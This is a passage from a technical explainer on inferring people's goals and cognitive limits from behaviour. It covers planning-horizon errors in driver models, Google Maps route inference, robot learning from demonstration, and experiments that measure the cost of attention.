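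A more realistic test used ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, while a trained neural network drove the simulated driver's car and could see only one other vehicle at a time. From about 12 minutes of driving each, the researchers recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers, such as a tendency to notice vehicles on a collision course. The estimates were less accurate with less data. The researchers say the next steps are to test on human drivers and to infer rewards and biases together. A value learner would need both, since it does not start out knowing what the driver wants.

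### Learning a task from one demonstration

Robotics researchers use the same idea to teach a robot a task from a few demonstrations instead of hundreds. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, a person guides a robot arm through a chore one to three times, and the system infers the intention behind the movements. A model that handles both images and text proposes possible intentions as short programs, such as one for standing utensils upright in a pot in order of size. A planner then scores each proposal by how sensible the demonstration would be if the person had that intention.

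The planner also works out other ways to carry out the same intention. Suppose a person moves a cup to a tray and then to a shelf. If she could easily have put it straight on the shelf, the stop at the tray is evidence that she wanted it on the tray first. If something blocked the direct route, the stop is much weaker evidence. The scoring rule allows for bounded rationality by applying the logit rule both to the person's choice of strategy and to how she carries it out.

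The researchers tested the system on four long tasks with a real arm. It recovered the intention from one demonstration in 75% of cases. After three demonstrations, the plans it produced for new scenes achieved the person's aim 57% of the time, compared with 10% without the planner's scores. In some failures, the robot inferred the right intention but could not find a workable plan in a cluttered scene.

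### Keeping the computation affordable

For the maze with two exits, the observer needs to run the planner only four times. With 1,000 candidate reward functions and 20 possible horizons, the observer needs 20,000 runs for every situation in which the person acted, and each run may involve a large search. Researchers reduce this work in different ways.

An anytime algorithm needs only one run for each reward function instead of 20. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues save computation by assuming that the player plans as she goes. The observer then has to extend a guessed plan only when the player reaches the end of it or does something unexpected, and never has to work out the best action in situations she doesn't visit. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* checks many possible movements at once on a graphics processor and reuses the results whenever two proposed intentions lead to the same planning problem.

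Another approach is to do most of the computation once, in advance. The study of simulated drivers used a network that had already learned to drive well and hid vehicles from it to simulate inattention, which avoided training a new driver for each simplified picture. Evaluating 166 such pictures took an hour on one graphics processor, and inferring one driver's biases then took three and a half minutes on a laptop. Kim and colleagues could not share computation between planning depths in this way, so they trained a separate planner for each of four depths, which took 4.0 to 4.4 times as much computing time as the standard method.

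Replacing exact inference with a neural network can reduce accuracy. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* trained a network on exact posteriors so that it could estimate new ones in a single step. The network ranked test environments by informativeness in nearly the same order as exact calculation did. But in the most informative environment, it identified the planning horizon of simulated people only 45% of the time, compared with 72% for exact inference. A network like this is useful for choosing which test to run, but the final inference about a person needs the slower exact calculation.

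### Signs that the inference has failed

A program that inverts a planner always returns an answer, even when the data carry no information about the question. The easiest failure to detect is a posterior that equals the prior. The study of test environments simulated people with planning horizons of one, two or three steps in webs with hidden payoffs, like those in the spider task. In a web only two steps deep, the simulated people all behaved alike, so exact inference identified the horizon correctly a third of the time, no better than chance. More data from the same web would not have helped. The observer needs a deeper web, just as the observer of the two exits needs to see a choice with both exits in view.

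A best-fitting value at the edge of the range the modeller tried is another warning sign. For the gem maze, Alanqary and colleagues tried logit models with betas from 0.125 to 4, and the lowest value fitted best. Each move costs one unit, so a player with a beta of 0.125 choosing between a step towards her goal and a step away from it would choose correctly only 56% of the time. She would wander almost at random, and there is no reason to expect that in this puzzle. A better explanation is that the low beta compensated for planning mistakes that the logit model could not represent.

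Results that change when the researcher repeats the analysis are also suspect. Kim and colleagues measured how much each person's inferred horizon changed near another vehicle. In their second task, overtaking on a highway, separate training runs gave quite different answers, with an agreement of 0.17 to 0.28, where 1 is perfect. A researcher can't tell what a person overlooked from an estimate that depends on the random starting point of the training.

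Methods that use particles can fail when one guess holds most of the weight. If one of ten guesses has 90% of the weight, the ten together carry about as much information as 1.2 equally weighted guesses, and if that guess is wrong, the program may have no good alternative left. The program built by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tracks this effective number of guesses. When it falls too low, the program copies the successful guesses and drops the others, and it can then add new ones, such as goals close to the player's position or plans that start from where an old plan went wrong. Alanqary and colleagues used 100 particles for each possible goal and averaged ten separate runs. If such runs disagree, the program needs more particles.

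Before using a method on real people, a modeller should test it on simulated people whose rewards and limits she knows. This can reveal failures like the one in the parked-car case, where the researchers could not recover that bias accurately even with a perfect model of the driver. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, because real people may not plan as the model assumes.

The hardest error to notice is leaving the person's true goal off the list of candidates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues considered only short lists of goals, and Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the list. If the woman in the maze wants to reach a drinking fountain beside the near exit, and not either exit, the observer will still become confident that she prefers one of the exits. One safeguard is to add the possibility that she is moving at random. If her path fits random movement better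 than it fits any goal on the list, the observer should look for other goals before concluding that she doesn't know what she is doing.

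## Using short planning horizons in models of drivers and robot users

A driver adjusts her speed and steering several times a second, so she can't plan a whole journey at that level of detail. Engineers usually assume that she plans the next few seconds, carries out the first part of the plan, and then plans again from her new position. They call this receding-horizon planning, because the end of the plan keeps moving ahead of her. At 30 metres per second, a driver with a three-second horizon plans the next 90 metres, and one second later her plan reaches 30 metres further. The calculation is the same as for a planner of fixed depth, with the depth often measured in seconds. Autonomous cars can plan in the same way, and *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) models both the human driver and the car as receding-horizon planners.

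### Three reasons for a short horizon

Modellers use short horizons for three different reasons, and they often don't make clear which one they have in mind.

A driver or robot user may really plan only a short way ahead. The short horizon then describes how the person plans, and the modeller would have no reason to change it if computers were faster.

The modeller may also use a short horizon so that the calculation finishes in time. A car can steer and accelerate in so many ways that searching far ahead is very slow. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Xu, Gao and Hsu, for example, matches a demonstration one short stretch at a time and joins the results, so that the method can handle complex systems. A horizon chosen for this reason depends on the available computing power, and the person being modelled may plan much further ahead.

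Finally, a short horizon makes sense because nobody can predict other road users for long. A detailed plan for passing the car in front is of little use if that car may brake in four seconds. Researchers who model drivers have the same difficulty. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that plans made with a driver's inferred rewards were only as accurate as the forecasts of the surrounding traffic. But this reason applies only to things that move unpredictably, and a driver still knows where the next junction will be.

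### How a wrong horizon distorts the inferred reward

Suppose a driver approaches a red light, and every driver in this example brakes at a constant rate and stops at the line. Each second before she reaches the line lowers her reward by 1 unit. Each second of braking at rate a lowers it by θa², where θ is how much she minds braking hard. From speed v, she brakes for v/a seconds, which lowers her reward by θav. Braking also makes her arrive v/(2a) seconds later than if she had driven to the line at full speed. If she sees the light from far away, the best trade-off is

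a* = 1 / √(2θ)

The speed cancels out, so the driver should brake at the same rate however fast she is going. If θ is 0.125, her ideal rate is 2 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, she would start braking 100 metres before the line.

But she only looks two seconds ahead, which is 40 metres at this speed. By the time her plan includes the light, she has to brake at 5 metres per second squared to stop for it. An observer who assumes that she saw the light from far away will solve the formula for θ, get 0.02, and conclude that she minds hard braking about a sixth as much as she really does. A car that used the inferred reward function to drive her home would brake hard at every light.

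| Approach speed | Her braking rate | θ the observer infers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 2.5 m/s² | 0.08 |
| 20 m/s | 5 m/s² | 0.02 |
| 30 m/s | 7.5 m/s² | 0.009 |

The table also shows how to detect the mistake. A driver who saw the light early and didn't mind hard braking would brake at 5 metres per second squared at every speed. If the inferred θ falls as the speed rises, the observer should suspect that the assumed horizon is wrong before concluding that the driver's preferences depend on her speed.

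An observer who assumes too short a horizon makes the opposite mistake. *Between Imitation and Intention Learning* (MacGlashan and Littman, 2015) introduced the method of inferring rewards for a receding-horizon planner, and showed that the inferred rewards can then include the value of later steps. Suppose someone walks down a corridor to an exit worth 10 units to her, and discounts each later step by a tenth. If the observer assumes that she looks only one step ahead, the exit can't explain why she set off towards it. The observer has to give every square its own reward, such as 7.3, 8.1 and 9 on the way to the exit. These numbers are the value of being on each square for someone who sees the whole corridor. An assistant that used them as rewards would treat standing next to the exit as almost as good for her as leaving.

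MacGlashan and Littman found this pattern in a 30 by 30 grid, where the true reward was 1 for a blue goal square, −10 for squares of three other colours and 0 elsewhere. Their program learned from four demonstrations. With a six-step horizon, the learned reward rose smoothly towards the goal and resembled the true value function more than the true reward. This was possible because they let the short-horizon versions reward closeness to each colour, which the version with a 45-step horizon could not do.

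They did not see this as a fault, because they wanted a program that would behave well without much computation. At a horizon of zero, the program only learns which action to take in each situation, which is imitation. As the horizon grows, the method approaches ordinary reward inference. In three new test problems on the grid, the program with a horizon of zero never reached the goal. With a horizon of six, it trained for 1.7 seconds and reached the goal every time, hitting one or two obstacles on the way. With a horizon of 45, it trained for 8 seconds and hit none. A horizon of six may work well for a robot that has to learn a chore from a few demonstrations, provided that nobody treats the learned reward as a description of what the demonstrator wants.

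### A car that plans around a driver's response

Autonomous cars have traditionally predicted where other cars will go and stayed out of their way. Such a car may merge behind another driver when she would have slowed down to let it in. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, had the car take her reaction into account:

u_R* = argmax R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R)), over all plans u_R of the car

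u_H*(u_R) = argmax R_H(x, u_R, u_H), over all plans u_H of the driver

Here x is the current position and speed of both cars, and R_R and R_H are the reward functions of the autonomous car and the driver. For each plan it considers, the autonomous car works out the driver's best reply over the same few steps and scores the two plans together. It replans at every step. R_H is a weighted sum of features, such as keeping to a preferred speed, staying in lane and avoiding other cars. Sadigh and colleagues infer the weights from recorded driving, assuming that the driver chooses among whole short plans by the logit rule.

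Recomputing a driver's best response to every plan the car might choose would take too long. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) instead calculates how that response shifts when the car's plan changes slightly. At the driver's best response, no small change to her own plan raises her reward. This must remain true as the car's plan changes, which determines how much her response shifts. The car can then improve its plan step by step in close to real time.

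The autonomous car behaved in ways that look like signaling, although nobody had programmed it to signal. It merged in front of a driver to slow her down, blocked two lanes to move her into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction so that she would go first. In a user study, people drove in a simulator with the car, and their cars changed position and speed as planned.

The study supports the claim that the car can influence drivers, but it is weak evidence about what drivers want, because almost anyone will brake when a car cuts in, whatever her horizon and exact reward weights. The model also assumes that the driver knows the car's plan for the next few steps and responds to it without trying to influence the car. Sadigh chose this simplification partly because the full two-player game is too hard to compute, and partly because people tend not to follow game-theoretic equilibria in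 everyday tasks. The assumption is most plausible over a short horizon, because a driver can guess what a car will do in the next second much better than in the next ten.

In a companion paper, *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues had the car nudge into a driver's lane to find out how she would respond. This identified driving styles significantly better than just watching. A later version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), lists a driver's attention level among the parameters of her utility function. This works for a car that only needs to predict whether she will brake, but it is a mistake for a value learner, because a driver who hasn't noticed the car and a driver who doesn't mind a small gap both keep going, though only the second has shown a preference.

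### Testing the driver model on real lane changes

The simulator in these user studies showed the road from above. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) argue in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* that engineers should also check such driver models against real traffic. They rebuilt the model from the 2018 paper and applied it to drone recordings of German motorways, which contained 5,581 suitable lane changes to the left.

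They kept the original's five-step horizon so that the calculation stayed manageable, and made each step one frame of the video, which ran at 25 frames per second. The modelled driver therefore looked 0.2 seconds ahead, or about 6 metres at the average speed. Computational limits and the video's frame rate determined this horizon, so it is not an estimate of how far ahead drivers plan.

Siebinga and colleagues fitted a separate set of weights to each lane change, then simulated the modelled driver in the same situation. They gave the model the exact future path of every other car, so bad forecasts could not explain its mistakes.

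| What the modelled driver did | Share of 3,279 cases |
|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the real driver had | 40.2% |
| Hit another vehicle | 26.7% |
| Stayed in its lane behind another vehicle | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

Even when the modelled driver changed lane, it did so much later than people do. At the moment of crossing, it would have hit the vehicle in front in about two seconds at its current closing speed, compared with about five seconds for the real drivers.

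Siebinga and colleagues traced many failures to the combination of a short horizon and a badly chosen feature. Someone who squeezes into a slow, crowded lane to get past a truck gains nothing in the next 0.2 seconds, so no set of feature weights could make the model copy her. The feature for avoiding collisions penalised closeness to other cars within an area of fixed size, which real drivers often enter when they change lane. The fitting procedure could match their behaviour only by giving this feature a low weight. As a result, the modelled driver had no incentive to leave its lane and drove into the vehicle ahead.

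For another 2,302 lane changes, the fitting failed altogether. In 97% of these, the procedure seemed to be converging on a reward for driving at the wrong speed. A short horizon could produce this result. A driver who hangs back to wait for a gap gains nothing within 0.2 seconds, so fitting with that horizon would treat driving slowly as something she enjoys. But Siebinga and colleagues suggest that the speed feature may be unsuitable, and they didn't try longer horizons, so it is unclear how much a better horizon alone would help. They expect more data would not fix the problem, because the fault lies in the features, not the weights.

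### Inferring a driver's own horizon

In *Inverse Resource Rational Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Model*, Ozkan and Ma (2022) treat the planning horizon as a property of the driver and try to infer it. One person drove behind another car in a simulator, 30 times in each of nine traffic scenarios. Ozkan and Ma used 225 of the 270 trajectories to fit the model and the other 45 to test it.

They cut the trajectories into 12-second stretches and tried horizons of 2, 3 and 4 seconds on each. For each horizon, the program divided the stretch into plans of that length and fitted weights for features such as smooth acceleration, speed and the gap to the car in front. It kept the horizon whose predicted driving had features closest to those of the real driving. The share of stretches that each horizon fit best became the probability that the driver uses it. To simulate the driver, the program draws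 a horizon and a set of weights at random from the fitted distributions and replans at every time step.

On the test runs, the typical error was 1.28 metres per second in speed and 0.51 metres per second squared in acceleration. Ozkan and Ma call these errors minor, but they give no results for any other model. A planner that always looked 3 seconds ahead or a simple rule for keeping a constant gap might have done as well.

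The mix of horizons differed between scenarios, which Ozkan and Ma take as evidence that a driver's cognitive resources vary over time, but their method can't support that conclusion. In an example stretch they present, all three horizons came close to the real speeds once the program had adjusted the weights. Because each horizon has its own set of weights, the weights can make up for a wrong horizon, and small chance features of the data may decide which horizon fits best. The comparison may also favour short horizons, because a 2-second plan restarts from the driver's real position twice as often as a 4-second plan.

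Even a real change in horizon would have more than one explanation. In stop-and-go traffic the car in front is harder to predict, so a driver with attention to spare might sensibly plan less far ahead. Ozkan and Ma also assume that drivers can predict the car in front well enough over a short horizon, so their model of mental limits also relies on the difficulty of forecasting. Their driver is a bounded planner but resource-rational only in name, since the model includes no penalty for looking further ahead. Kim and colleagues let the horizon vary with the situation, which at least makes it possible to test what lengthens or shortens it.

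### A horizon set by the computing budget

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) used 110 million recorded trips to infer what travellers want from a route. Their road network has about 200 million states, each a stretch of road, and the actions are turns. Their method, receding horizon inverse planning, gives every possible route over the first H turns some probability, with higher probabilities for routes with higher rewards. After that, it assumes that the traveller follows the best route to the destination, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds quickly.

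H therefore sets how much of the expensive calculation to do, and the traveller knows the way to her destination whatever its value. MacGlashan and Littman, by contrast, counted everything beyond the horizon as zero. Three values of H give methods that already existed:

- With H = 0, the traveller always takes the best route, which is the assumption of an older method called maximum margin planning.
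- With H = 1, she chooses each turn by the logit rule and expects to follow the best route afterwards. This is Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method.
- With H infinite, she chooses among whole routes by the logit rule. This is maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

The final worldwide system predicted the exact route of 49.6% of car trips, compared with 42.8% for a method that used predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Barnes and colleagues report a relative improvement of 15.9% for cars and 24.1% for two-wheelers such as mopeds. They compared horizons in nine smaller test regions, where each method's best results were as follows.

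| Horizon | Exact route, cars | Exact route, two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.5% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| Best of 2, 10 and 100 | 50.3% | 55.6% |
| Infinite | 50.1% | 54.9% |

A horizon of 10 gave the best routes and trained 70% faster than an infinite one. It beat the next-best method by only about 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.051 for cars and 0.122 for two-wheelers). Replacing a simple weighted sum of road features with the most flexible reward function gained 4.8 points for cars. Barnes and colleagues suggest that travellers may consider many routes within some horizon and approximate the rest, but a 0.2-point difference is weak evidence about how people think. The trips also come from people who had navigation switched on, so many were probably following directions a computer had planned all the way to the destination.

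The flexible reward function improved predictions partly by compensating for errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was always open. The system learned a large positive reward for that stretch, which produced the right route but would be absurd as a description of what drivers in Nottingham value. According to econirl's *RHIP*, the documentation of a software package that includes the method, changing the horizon changes the model of behaviour but does not by itself make the reward identifiable.

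### Choosing a horizon

The modeller should first express the horizon in seconds or metres, since five steps can mean 0.2 seconds in one dataset and five seconds in another. The horizon should then be long enough to include the benefit of the behaviour being modelled. Overtaking a truck takes many seconds, so a model with a 0.2-second horizon can only reproduce it by distorting the weights in its objective function.

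If the computer can't search that far, the modeller can keep the detailed search short and add a rough estimate of what comes after it, as Barnes and colleagues do. In the red-light example, an observer who can search only two seconds ahead could add the discomfort of stopping from wherever each plan ends, so that the modelled driver takes the light into account. If the problem is forecasting what other vehicles will do, the modeller can shorten the horizon for those vehicles and leave it long for lights, junctions and bends.

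Estimating a person's horizon requires situations where the horizon affects behaviour, such as approaches to the same light at different speeds or with different views of it. The modeller should fit one set of weights per driver across these situations, because separate weights for each horizon can hide an incorrect horizon. Reporting the weights under several fixed horizons also helps. If a driver seems to hate hard braking under a 2-second horizon but not to mind it under a 5-second one, the data are not enough to determine how much the driver dislikes it.

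Predictive accuracy on new trips is a useful check, but it isn't enough to choose the horizon. With few demonstrations, a horizon that is too short can predict better than the true one, because a simpler model is less likely to fit noise in the data. Siebinga and colleagues recommend letting the modelled driver drive, checking first whether it makes the same manoeuvres as people, and only then comparing gaps and timing. An average distance error would miss many failures, since a modelled car that hits its neighbour may be only a metre or two from where the real driver was.

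If a model leaves out part of a driver's reward, the driver can appear to have an unusual planning horizon. Sun and colleagues found that adding a term for courtesy helped explain real driving. Without such a term, a driver who slows down early to let someone merge might seem to be reacting to something far ahead. Attention causes similar confusion, because a driver may plan far enough ahead and still not notice a hazard. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models this limit on attention.

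A planning horizon of a few seconds does not capture how people adapt to a machine over weeks. Drivers who find that autonomous cars always yield may start to cut in front of them, and someone who works beside a robot arm every day will learn when it stops for her. An observer who ignored this learning could mistake it for a change in people's preferences, such as a greater willingness to take risks.

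An observer that can also act can point out a distant consequence, as an assistant could by telling the cyclist about the hill. For example, a car could sound a chime 100 metres before a red light and record whether the driver then brakes more gently.

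## Separating the cost of thinking from what the person wants

A woman renews the same health plan every January, although another plan would give her the same cover for $120 less. An assistant can't tell from her renewals alone whether she likes her insurer or has just never taken the hour needed to compare plans. It should leave her plan alone in the first case and find her the cheaper one in the second.

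A similar question arises about the driver who braked late for a red light, and an observer could answer it by watching her approach at different speeds. The observer always needs some extra information of this kind, because a record of choices alone is never enough to separate the cost of thinking from what the person wants.

### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner and a reward function compatible with a policy if the planner, given that reward function, returns that policy. They assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation adds nothing. They prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy under some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return that policy. For example, the woman could want anything and renew her plan by reflex.

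An assistant that tried to play safe could still do badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half the largest amount that any policy could lose under any reward function.

Scientists who face many explanations of the same data usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the policy itself. But some absurd explanations are hardly any longer:

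- She wants nothing, and her planner always returns what she in fact does.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, for its own sake, and takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

An observer can't even use simplicity to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If a sensible model describes her as trying to save money, the observer can reverse the sign of every reward and add an instruction for the planner to reverse it back. The program grows by only a few characters and predicts the same behavior, but it now describes a woman who wants to waste money and plans so badly that she saves it.

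Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, how strong anchoring is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. The results about simplicity depend on the choice of computer language, since someone could design one in which the sensible account is a single character. But nobody has a good reason to use such a language unless they already know which account is sensible.

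Separating the cost of thinking from what a person wants requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, assumptions about the reward function or the planner that no observation of behaviour could establish. People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what someone else wanted and where that person went wrong.

Two modest assumptions rule out the absurd explanations in the list. The first is that raising an option's payoff makes the woman more likely to take it, so she isn't acting by reflex or trying to do badly. The second is that rewards depend on outcomes such as money, time and health, and not on the actions themselves, so she isn't renewing her plan for the sake of renewing it. Most bounded planning models make both assumptions, but the assumptions don't determine how much she cares or how costly she finds thinking.

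### Different values, same choices

Suppose Ana values the better of two options at $4 and the worse at $2, and her cost of information, λ, is 1. Bea values the same options at $8 and $4, and her λ is 2. The options look alike to both of them before they investigate, so the ordinary logit rule applies. The log-odds of choosing the better option, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by that of the other option, are

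log-odds = (v_better − v_worse) / λ

This ratio is 2 for both women, so each picks the better option 88% of the time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives a more general version of the rule for sequences of choices, in which the probabilities also depend only on the values divided by a scale factor.

The difference matters to an assistant because dollars have the same value for both women. Ana would pay up to $2 to swap the worse option for the better one, and Bea up to $4. If the swap costs $1, the assistant should make it for either woman, so it doesn't need to know which one it is serving. If the swap costs $3, the assistant should make it only for Bea.

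The table shows the log-odds after several changes, with the probability of choosing the better option in brackets.

| Change | Ana (4 and 2, λ = 1) | Bea (8 and 4, λ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 (88%) | 2 (88%) |
| $1 bonus for the better option | 3 (95%) | 2.5 (92%) |
| $2 bonus for the worse option | 0 (50%) | 1 (73%) |
| λ rises by 1 | 1 (73%) | 1.33 (79%) |
| All payoffs double | 4 (98%) | 4 (98%) |
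| λ doubles | 1 (73%) | 1 (73%) |

An observer can separate a person's cost of thinking, λ, from her payoffs by adding a bonus of known dollar value. A bonus of b dollars for the better option raises the log-odds of choosing it by b/λ, so the observer can work out λ and then the difference in payoffs between the options. Doubling every payoff, or doubling λ, doesn't help, because two people with the same ratio of payoffs to λ would respond identically.

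The bonus has to go to whichever option is better that day. If one option always got it, the women would come to expect more from that option, and this would also change their choices, as it changed the traveller's.

The choice of bonus also affects how much data the observer needs. With the $1 bonus for the better option, she would need roughly 400 to 450 choices, starting from even odds, to become 95% sure whether she was watching Ana or Bea. With the $2 bonus for the worse option, she would need about 25. People who already choose well have little room to improve, so making the options closer in value is more informative.

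### What economists hold fixed

Economists have worked on a version of this problem since the 1980s. Their dynamic discrete choice models describe someone who repeatedly picks from a few options and takes later consequences into account. Rawat and Rust describe one for car ownership in Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax had varied so little that past behaviour could not directly show how people would respond to a lower one, so the economists estimated what car buyers wanted and predicted their response from that. A value learner also needs to estimate what a person wants whenever it acts for them in new circumstances.

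Rawat and Rust count 211 unknowns in one of these models with 10 situations and 2 actions: a discount factor, 10 rewards and 200 beliefs about where each action leads. The person's policy provides only 10 numbers from which to estimate them. A researcher can always fit the policy perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. Like the explanation that the woman renews for the sake of renewing, this fit will usually predict the person's behaviour wrongly when their circumstances change.

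Economists often fix some of the unknowns by assuming that people's beliefs about consequences are correct and that the reward for one action in each situation is known. Rawat and Rust cite work by Lee and colleagues on people who read fiction in instalments and can stop at any point. Lee and colleagues set the reward for stopping to zero, which lets them separate how much a reader enjoys a chapter from how much she looks forward to the next.

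Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption of this kind gives wrong rewards even when the model fits the choices perfectly. The cost of thinking can cause this error. Suppose an hour of comparing health plans is as bad for the woman as losing $150, so she renews her plan and passes up a $120 saving every year. An observer who sets the reward for renewing to zero and leaves effort out of the model has to conclude that she dislikes something about the other plan enough to outweigh the saving, although she has never read about it.

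Another approach is to watch the same person in two environments where actions have different consequences. Cao and colleagues proved that this determines the person's rewards up to a constant if the environments differ enough. Their proof assumes that the person plans well in both. But a new environment may also change how a bounded planner thinks. In the spider task, people changed their planning strategy when the large payoffs moved.

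Researchers can also assume what people want and infer their beliefs from their choices. Professional tennis players presumably want to win the game, so Anderson and colleagues could infer from where the players served what they believed about their chances.

### Five ways to measure the cost of thinking

An observer can **vary the difficulty and keep the stakes fixed**. If an assistant shows the woman a one-line comparison of the two plans and she switches, she had been avoiding reading the small print. If she renews anyway, she probably likes her insurer or doesn't care about $120. This assumes that the summary only reduces the effort and doesn't also push her towards switching. Felso used this method in the spider task by adding a wait after each click. The method can show that effort mattered, but the observer can't tell how much without knowing the dollar value of the change in effort,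 as the last row of the table for Ana and Bea shows. Felso knew the length of each wait but not how much each person minded waiting.

One method is to vary the stakes and keep the difficulty fixed. This assumes that a larger prize makes people try harder without changing how hard the task is for them. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) reports that accuracy on the harder version of its ball task rose from 62% when a right answer paid $2 to 77% when it paid $30.

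These figures put bounds on the cost of attention without assuming a formula for it. If we treat the group as one person who values dollars at face value, the extra 15 percentage points of accuracy at the $30 prize earned her $4.50 per question on average, so the extra attention cost her at most $4.50. At the $2 prize, the same improvement would have earned her 30 cents and she did not make it, so the cost was at least 30 cents. Testing prizes between $2 and $30 would narrow this range.

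Caplin and Dean also give a test for whether any cost of attention could explain a set of choices. Suppose someone is right two thirds of the time in a task that pays $10 for a right answer in one state and $20 in the other, and three quarters of the time in a task that pays $10 in both. Her expected earnings from the two tasks total $17.50. If she had swapped her levels of attention, they would have totaled $17.92 for the same total effort, so no cost of attention could explain her choices. In the ball task, 83% of participants showed no significant violation of this test.

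A related test works even if the observer doesn't know the payoffs. Suppose a guest has two unlabelled flasks, one of coffee and one of tea, and a third flask labelled coffee. She checks the unlabelled flasks and drinks from the one with coffee. When the labelled flask is gone, she drinks from the unlabelled flask on the left without checking. She could have had coffee without checking the first time, so checking must have had no attention cost for her, and she should have checked the second time too. Unless she has no preference between the drinks, no combination of tastes and attention costs explains both choices. Tests like this can show that a model is wrong, but they do not measure how much she likes coffee.

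**Researchers can measure the cost of thinking first, in tasks with known payoffs.** Dewan and Neligh (2019), in *Estimating Information Cost Functions in Models of Rational Inattention*, asked 81 people how many dots were on a screen. The answer was always between 38 and 42, and there was no time limit. Each person did the task 100 times, with a different prize each time, from 1 to 100 points. Each point was a one-percentage-point chance of winning $10 or $20. Dots suit this purpose better than gambles because the right choice between gambles depends on the person's preferences, so the experimenter can't tell a mistake from a preference.

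If C(P) is the cost of reaching accuracy P and r is the prize, the person picks P to maximise rP − C(P). At the best P, a little more accuracy costs as much as it earns:

r = C′(P)

Her accuracy at each prize therefore shows her marginal cost at that accuracy. Suppose she gets 20% right by guessing, and her accuracy P rises by 1 percentage point for every 0.8 points of prize. Her cost function is then 40(P − 0.2)². If she later reaches 50% in a similar task with an unknown prize, we can use this cost function to infer what the prize is worth to her. Her marginal cost at 50% is 80 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 24, so she values the prize at 24 points.

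The answers of 70 of the 81 participants were consistent with some cost of information, but only 42 of those 70 were clearly more accurate when the prize was larger. An observer could infer little or nothing about the stakes from the accuracy of the other 39 participants. The 42 also differed in their cost functions. The entropy cost fitted 19 of them best, although earlier experiments had found that it predicts too strong a response to incentives. A fixed cost for thinking hard fitted 10 best, a generalised entropy cost fitted 7, and a cost based on the precision of a noisy signal fitted 6.

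The fixed effort limits what an observer can infer about how much a person values a prize. Suppose someone gets 30% right without trying, and can get 80% right by making a fixed effort that is as bad for her as losing 30 points. She makes the effort whenever the prize is worth more than 60 points to her. An observer who sees her get 80% right can infer that she valued the prize at more than 60 points, but can't tell whether she valued it at 61 or 6,000.

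The main assumption is that the cost of thinking carries over from the measured task to the decision being studied. Dewan and Neligh give no evidence that someone who finds counting dots easy also finds choosing a health plan easy. A better calibration task would resemble the real decision, such as choosing between made-up health plans for a hypothetical customer whose needs the experimenter has specified.

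**Pooling data from people who share a goal but differ in how far ahead they plan can help reveal what they value.** Suppose a cheap plan saves $100 this year but leaves out a treatment that people will need next year. The log-odds of taking the cheap plan are 1 among people who look one year ahead and −2 among people who look two years ahead. If the two groups have the same values and the same λ, the saving raises the log-odds by 1 and the missing treatment lowers them by 3, so the treatment is worth $300 to them. Rawat and Rust cite a theoretical result of this kind by Yao and colleagues, who showed that observing experts with different planning horizons determines both their rewards and their discount factors.

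Jacob and colleagues made the same assumption when they fitted one reward function and several inference budgets to agents in a maze. It is reasonable for chess players, who all want to win, but riskier for people choosing health plans. Those who look only one year ahead may be healthier or about to change jobs, and the observer would then mistake a difference in needs for a difference in planning.

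**Observing one person at several horizons** avoids the problem of different people wanting different things. The calculation is the same, but one person makes both sets of choices, first in a hurry and later with plenty of time. This method assumes that extra time changes only how far ahead she looks, but the four-in-a-row players also seemed to overlook more patterns when they had more time.

### Fixing the payoffs and inferring the limits

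In some jobs, the researcher can say fairly well what the person ought to be aiming for. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) divides a model's parameters into those the researcher fixes as a standard and those inferred from behaviour. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning fixes perfect rationality and infers the reward. The paper shows that the researcher can instead fix the reward and infer the limits on the person's rationality.

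Their example is a doctor who can either keep testing a patient or give a diagnosis. Each test costs 1 unit and is right 70% of the time. A correct diagnosis earns 10 units and a wrong one loses 36. Half the patients are ill, so the chance of illness is 84% after two positive tests and 93% after three. An unbiased doctor waits for the third positive test.

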